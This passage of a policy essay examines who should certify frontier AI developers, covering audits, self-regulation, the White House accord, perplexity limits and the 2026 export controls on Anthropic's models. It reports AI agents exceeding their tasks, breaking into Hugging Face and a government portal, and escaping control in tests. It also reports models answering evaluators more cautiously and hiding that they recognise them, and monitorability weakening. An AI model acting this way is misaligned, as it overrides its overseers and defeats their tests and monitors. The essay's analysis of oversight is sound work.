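METR, an independent non-profit, also needs companies' cooperation to see confidential information. Besides reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report, it investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face and published its findings in August 2026. Such an investigation can explain a failure that earlier tests did not predict, but only after the damage has occurred.

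A developer can withhold a lot from all these evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator and could influence when it worked, what it examined and what it published. A company may also have models that no evaluator knows about. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. This gives the state some information about hidden models, but the developer still writes the assessment.

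### What tests can miss

Evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and even experts overlook some. During one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents went well outside their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. The institute had resumed most of its evaluations by the start of October. The incident shows that evaluations can cause harm, so giving more groups access to powerful models for testing carries some risk.

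Models may also behave differently when a request appears to come from an evaluator. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to give more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. If a model responds to auditors the same way, its test results will look better than its ordinary behaviour. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this visibly.

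Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Evaluators could combine these samples, which show how a model usually behaves, with deliberate tests that explore situations that have not yet arisen.

A developer can also watch its agents while they work and stop them before they do harm. This depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds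 that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The institute had expected some decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had drawn on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, gave a fairly reassuring personal view at the time, saying that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things and that oversight was "not great, not terrible". The December findings don't contradict that, but they make it risky to assume that a monitor will work equally well on the next model. In the worked safety case, the developer would have to repeat the 60 staged attempts for every new agent, and a clean result would be less reassuring if the agent had become better at hiding what it was doing.

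### Who pays, who appoints and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a client's money may hesitate to criticise that client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors are especially exposed to this problem because there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could ruin a specialist firm.

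At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would forbid auditors to take payment from the companies they audit. Governments could meet this condition by charging every frontier developer a fee and paying the auditors from the proceeds. A few million dollars a year is trivial for companies worth more than a trillion. Finding qualified auditors is harder than funding them, because an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team that built the model. Chiodo says auditors can't audit a development role that none of them understands.

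The choice of auditor matters as much as the payment, since a developer that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this, along with waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. A non-profit body, using government-approved standards, would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. If an industry body certified the auditors instead, the companies might gain influence over both the auditors and those who oversee them.

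In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have similar access to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo fears that evaluators would be reluctant to criticise people who had become their friends. Rotating the evaluators might reduce this danger, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

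Critics also worry about what Anthropic could remove from published findings. Amodei would let the company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a weakness could help attackers exploit it, but the company need not make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and the same mediators could rule on redactions after reading the full report.

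### Limits that outsiders could verify

Auditors may find it easier to check whether a developer is staying within agreed limits than whether it is safe. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. The companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The two claims depend on each other because restraint is risky for either country if it cannot tell whether the other is cheating.

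The case for outside auditing is strongest for limits that auditors can measure. If a rule capped the computing power of a training run, auditors could compare the company's logs with its chips and electricity use. They could also check whether a run began before a regulator had approved it. Neither check requires them to understand how the model works internally. A ban on training models with dangerous goals would be much harder to verify, because nobody yet has a reliable way to find such goals in a model that hides them.

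However, limits that are easy to measure may not restrict the things that matter most. A company could stay under a cap on computing power while better algorithms made its models steadily more dangerous. Governments would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, so they would need to know about improvements that companies try to keep secret.

Within one country, assurance level 2 or 3 might be enough, especially if the law protected whistleblowers and punished false statements. For an agreement between rival states, Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may be necessary, but they considered it infeasible in January 2026. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that governments fund research on verification and that a fully verifiable data centre be built, so important parts of the technology still need work. Even the optimistic date for level 4 is late 2027, after the summer when some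 people think AI could be training its own successors.

Partial verification could still change developers' behaviour. In models by Fudenberg and Koh and in *Racing to Ruin*, firms find restraint harder when they cannot see what their rivals are doing. If auditors could show each developer that its rivals had slowed down, fewer developers could justify racing by saying that others will build superintelligence anyway. Auditors would not have to decide which developer deserves to go first, which their present methods cannot establish.

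## Can competing companies certify themselves?

Auditors can report what they find at a developer, but someone else must decide whether it is good enough, and at present that is usually the developer. Self-certification means a developer, or a group of developers, judges its own fitness to build superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies signed a safety pledge at the White House, planned their own standards body and began to discuss limits on how capable their models may become.

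### The unilateralist's curse

An honest, careful company can still be wrong when it certifies itself. When several such companies decide separately, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose building a certain system has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each developer makes its own estimate, which has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and builds if the estimate is above zero.

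1. A developer builds if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time.
2. It holds back the other 84% of the time.
3. If five developers make independent errors, all five hold back 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time.
4. At least one of them therefore builds 58% of the time.

With ten developers the figure is 82%. Nobody in this example is reckless, and every developer is as good at estimating as the others.

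The developers can do much better if they average their estimates and all accept the result, because independent errors tend to cancel out. This helps less when they make the same mistakes. The table gives the chance that somebody builds the harmful system when there are five developers:

| The developers' estimates | Each decides alone | The average decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 1.3% |
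| Half of the error variance is common to all | 41% | 10% |
| Identical errors | 16% | 16% |
| Independent errors, but every estimate is 1 too high | 97% | 50% |

AI companies probably make many of the same errors, because they train models in similar ways, read the same research and hire each other's staff. Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, since five developers who think alike are no more likely to build than one. But they also make a group verdict less reliable, so agreement among the companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

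Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should be more reluctant to do so when others could too. Developers can follow it by sharing evidence, deferring to a group decision or setting themselves a higher bar. In the example, the chance that at least one of the five builds would fall back to 16% if each built only when its estimate was above about 0.8, instead of zero. Giving every developer a veto would be too restrictive, because if the true value were +1, at least one of the five would block the beneficial project 58% of the time.

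A developer could also learn from its rivals' decisions not to build superintelligence. If four others could have built it and chose not to, the fifth should suspect that its own view is too optimistic. In a race, however, it is hard to tell whether rivals have chosen not to build or are only slower.

The last row of the table concerns conflict of interest. A company that builds a profitable system keeps much of the profit, while the whole world shares the risk. If this made every estimate 1 too high, a group verdict would be no better than a coin toss, because averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone has.

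Such a bias can matter even when nobody lies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) relays a New York Times report that, in the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

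On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia.

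The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four steps as layers of protection. Each company should:

1. introduce controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. give a team inside the company enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems;
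3. hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
4. set up a committee of its own board to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

The audits therefore go to the company's directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives them or can punish a company for what they reveal. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump instead called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not specify them.

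The accord does not change who chooses the companies' boards, and a board committee is only as independent as the people who choose the board. Some of the four steps repeat what the companies were already doing or had promised.

The accord could still do some good. Suppose audits gave each of the five developers in the example better information and halved its typical error. The chance that at least one of them would build the harmful system would fall from 58% to 11%, even though each still decided alone and nobody faced a penalty. But audits would not correct an estimate that was too high because the developer wanted to build. If all five estimates were still 1 too high, the chance that somebody would build would remain 97%.

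Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Two days after the signing, Görgen wrote that the committee had no defined membership, timetable or powers.

Outside evaluation has made some progress since. Shortly before the signing, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners had endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They argued that companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie their payment to their findings, and that evaluators should have full editorial control over their reports.

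In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It shows how close a leading company has come to these conditions. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, since such details could make the race faster. The redactions still leave readers unable to check the conclusions, and the evaluators did not have full editorial control.

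Legal pressure has come from outside the accord. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed another pledge, agreeing to ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed before the companies agreed.

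### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Under the White House accord, each company still reaches its own verdict, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan that could lead to a shared one. The plan began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

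The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI counterpart would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

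At first the companies wanted the federal government to oversee the body. The Trump administration drafted an executive order, but too few of the president's officials supported it, so the companies decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September they were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out what the body could do to a company that broke its rules. It was unclear whether the White House accord would absorb the new body or exist alongside it.

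The power to certify auditors may matter more than the power to write tests. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. If the companies also decide together who counts as an auditor, a firm that is too strict could lose its certificate as well as a client. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write corporate standards on climate and energy, recommends that these bodies publish who funds them and on what conditions, and that they prevent any one interest from dominating. It also recommends that the industry have no part in choosing the members who are supposed to represent everybody else. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt all of these protections without waiting for a government.

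### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people as much power over their lives as possible. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they want every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

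The essay proposes that the labs agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This standard does not depend on how a lab compares with its rivals. Altman and Brockman want all labs to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

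They favour measuring capability by perplexity, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

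OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, and measures it on its own private code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of 2.7. The Rupture Brief adds that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. The next group of new capabilities might appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity close to 2. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do, so a limit would have to be precise.

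Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concedes that publishing the scores tells competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Perplexity has an advantage over the caps on computing power that others have proposed, because it falls when a company finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate metric and quotes a METR employee who finds it "directionally much better than just compute".

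Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One drawback is that each company measures loss on different code, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.70 at Anthropic. An outside body could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text. It would have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

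A bigger difficulty is that training continues after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can add a lot of capability without changing the pretraining score. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on a capability index Kaplan uses, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. If the labs limited only pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

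Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as their essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a lab that waited for proof of safety would be accepting a serious limit. But under Pachocki's version, each lab would decide for itself whether it had reached the shared safety milestone, so the unilateralist's curse would apply again at every threshold. Kaplan's reply goes further, with evaluators inside the labs, independent testers, and regulatory scrutiny to deter companies from gaming the measure.

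### Why let the companies try?

The companies' first argument is that they understand the technology best. Trump made the same point after the White House meeting, saying it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". Standards that company experts have tried out may also be better than ones that officials invent. UK AISI hopes to develop good practice with the industry first, and expects that this practice could later inform formal technical standards.

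Competing companies can also act quickly. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish perplexity scores, but OpenAI published its scores on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later, along with an assessment of the measure's advantages and drawbacks.

Finally, there is little regulation for self-regulation to replace. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Johnson thinks the AI principles that a House task force drew up earlier are already obsolete. The accord leaves room for its steps to become law later, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

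These are good reasons to prefer self-regulation to nothing, but they do not show that companies can be trusted with a decision as large as who should build superintelligence. Huang said at the White House that innovation and safety do not conflict. OpenAI's remark about the cost of its pause suggests that they can, and a certifier has to be reliable especially when safety costs money.

### Brokers, reactors and the 737 MAX

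FINRA is a private organization that works under a federal law from 1938. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine them, suspend their staff or expel them, and expulsion puts a firm out of business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from those it punishes.

The SEC has needed those powers. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police the dealers, had not stopped this. In 1996 the SEC censured the predecessor and got it to promise to spend $100 million on better enforcement. But putting an agency above a self-regulator doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught. Neither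 FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff, a prominent broker, before his enormous fraud collapsed in 2008.

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the industry's operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their peers have done. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a bad grade costs the plant's operator money.

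Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, became stricter in the same period. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called the operators "hostages of each other". They knew that a second meltdown anywhere could close the whole industry. Most were also regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they had learned.

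Even so, INPO's private pressure sometimes failed. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left the next year. INPO's criticism had much more effect once a regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

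Self-certification went badly wrong at Boeing even with a regulator involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency but remain on the company's payroll. The agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX airliner by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

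The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Boeing was rushing to match a new aircraft from Airbus. It had also promised one airline a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to play down how much the new software mattered. In a 2016 internal survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of the Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but that power was of little use while it relied on Boeing to tell it what was wrong.

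| Arrangement | Government supervisor | Consequence for a company that fails | Do rivals suffer too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Fines, or expulsion from the business | Somewhat |
| INPO | NRC | Bad grade, dearer insurance; NRC can close the plant | Yes, severely |
| Boeing's own certifiers | FAA, relying on Boeing's information | FAA can refuse or withdraw approval | Little; Airbus could gain |
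| White House accord | None appointed at the signing | None stated | Somewhat |
| Standards Authority (planned) | None | Not yet set out | Somewhat |

Self-regulation worked best where a public authority could step in and knew enough to tell when it should. It also helped when companies faced consequences for failing and had reason to fear one another's mistakes. Most of the time, both FINRA and INPO had such an authority and consequences for failure. INPO's members also had unusually strong reason to fear one another's mistakes.

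Each AI company's fate depends to some extent on how the others behave. OpenAI's incidents brought the whole industry to the White House, and a catastrophe at one company could lead to a ban on all of them. But the companies also compete for the same customers, and each may expect a very large reward for being first. In this respect they are more like Boeing than like nuclear operators, who could share their lessons freely. Anthropic redacted its evidence to avoid helping other developers.

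A self-regulator for superintelligence would also have to work before the first serious failure. By contrast, the SEC and the NRC corrected failures that had gone on for years, and the nuclear industry founded INPO only after a meltdown.

### Outsiders, small rivals and antitrust law

The most common complaint about the companies' plans is that they include no penalties. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only liability, regulation and an end to the race can reduce the risks. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop among ten gaps in the control of AI. The companies could create a penalty by contract. For instance, each could deposit a sum that it would lose for breaking the rules, though the sum would have to be enormous to deter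 a company worth over a trillion dollars.

A self-regulator also cannot bind developers that don't join. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and a reckless developer has the least reason to join. FINRA avoids this problem because the law makes membership compulsory. The responsible-builder-first argument is that careful developers should reach superintelligence before careless rivals, so a body that binds only careful developers might make matters worse by slowing them down.

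Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the leaders will use safety rules against them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel". In his view, everybody agrees that AI needs guardrails, and the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. An expensive test that OpenAI can afford might keep out a small competitor whose models pose little danger. Applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models would reduce this problem. Giving smaller developers and independent experts votes on the rules would also help, though a company that wants to catch up might vote for weak rules.

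Gomez's word also has a legal meaning. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a promise by the leading labs not to build more capable models looks a lot like such an agreement. Citing safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineers' society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding helped prevent dangerous buildings. The agreements that would do most to slow a race are therefore the most likely to end up in court. Agreements on how to test models carry less legal risk, and federal law already gives registered standards bodies some protection from damages.

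Government supervision would strengthen the companies' legal position. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, a state agency controlled by practising dentists, could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law because no state official actively supervised it. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. A body run by three AI companies alone would have even less legal protection.

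## Can a national government choose the builder?

A national government can stop a developer that never agreed to follow any rules. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, without a licensing law or a published standard for deciding which models are too dangerous.

### The Fable and Mythos order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under its voluntary framework, developers could offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

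A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national access, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

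The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented. Over the next 18 days the dispute went like this:

1. On 16 June, Bloomberg published the letter.
2. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.
3. On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees.
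4. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan adds that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of promises is longer and includes early government access to models and safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. These terms resemble licence conditions, except that one company negotiated them while two of its products were switched off.

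### Two accounts of the danger

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the government's case as presented by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, a flaw he thought serious enough to let someone use the model as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

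Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a broader reason that an unnamed official gave Axios. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. That reason would apply to any model with similar abilities, however good its safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the report, by Amazon researchers, showed only minor weaknesses that less capable models could also find. It argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

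Both sides gave reason for suspicion. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. Anthropic wanted to restore a product with hundreds of millions of users.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two theories of when a government should control a model. Under an incremental-risk theory, officials ask whether the model would let an adversary do something that existing models do not. Under a capability-based theory, a dangerous ability justifies control even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence used the incremental-risk theory. The best argument for the capability-based theory is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may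 act too late. Hoefer notes that CAISI could already test models, but no published rule connected its findings to restrictions.

Both theories would cover the first superintelligence, because no existing model could match it, but they could differ over the second. Under the incremental theory, a careless developer that finished a few months later could argue that the danger already existed and that stopping its model would achieve little.

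The department's legal authority was also doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the department's own explanation of a 2016 rule, in which the department stated that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that House members thought the department lacked this power.

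### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The government allowed a wide release in early July, after more testing by CAISI (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

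Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Two weeks before the preview, the government had forced a rival to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming its critic, argued that the United States now had an "informal" licensing regime, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he imagines a country with no drug regulator, whose officials boast that they do not license drugs. They ban a drug indefinitely after it puts a few patients in hospital, and nobody can tell whether they want a remedy for that side effect, a remedy for all side effects,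 or an apology. Ball found the real dispute hard to analyse because there was no policy text to criticise.

Under a formal licensing system, an applicant would normally know the criteria in advance, receive written reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal. Officials could still be wrong or biased, but a court could check their decision against the criteria and the reasons they gave.

A formal licence to build superintelligence would also have to come earlier than the government's interventions did. It would have to come before the training run, when there is no finished model to test and the decision depends heavily on the developer itself. In June, officials restricted who could use two companies' finished models but did not stop either company from training more powerful ones.

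### How regulators judge an applicant

Regulators in several dangerous industries already examine the applicant as well as the product. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may consider the character of a company that wants to run a reactor, along with its technical and financial qualifications. Under the traditional procedure, the company needs a permit to build the reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Control room operators need their own licences, which involve written and practical examinations.

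In 1980, after inspectors found serious problems at a nuclear construction site in South Texas, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that it could refuse a company a licence solely for not knowing what was happening on its own site. The utility replaced its main contractor and eventually got its licences. A similar rule would be useful in AI. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal, and under such a rule that ignorance would count against the company.

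In aviation, the FAA certifies an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's ability to build it correctly, and the airline that flies it. The Transportation Department separately decides whether a new airline is "fit, willing, and able" by examining its managers, its finances, and its willingness to obey the law. The FAA can also restrict a manufacturer that has already qualified. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the agency stopped Boeing from increasing production of the model until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer keep selling its existing models but forbid it to train a stronger one.

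Financial regulators go furthest in judging individuals. In Britain, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it gives someone a top job. Under the "fit and proper" test, officials consider the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each senior manager must also have a written statement of responsibilities, which makes it harder for managers to shift blame after a failure. Anyone who wants to buy a large stake in the bank needs approval too. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarises an interview in which Ball argued that the government should oversee frontier labs as it oversees banks, by regulating the company instead of each product.

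These tests can go badly wrong. In 2010 the British regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with very little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital.

Even an accurate regulator can approve many unfit developers if fit ones are rare. Suppose one developer in ten is fit to build superintelligence, and the regulator judges 90% of both fit and unfit developers correctly. Out of 100 applicants, it would approve 9 of the 10 fit ones and 9 of the 90 unfit ones, so half of those it approves would be unfit.

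A second test of equal accuracy, with independent errors, would raise a successful applicant's chance of being fit to 90%, though the two tests together would reject 19% of fit applicants. But if both tests rely on the same documents from the company, the second may add almost nothing. The FAA had this problem with the 737 MAX, because its officials depended on what Boeing told them.

### A licence for superintelligence, stage by stage

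Belfield's plan for AI regulation ends with a regulator approving training runs in advance. Practice in the older industries suggests that the regulator should also check the people and owners before that, and require separate permissions for using and releasing the model.

| Stage | Existing model | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before it acquires the computing power | Fit-and-proper test | Honest and competent managers; known owners; no concealed incidents; someone who can overrule the chief executive |
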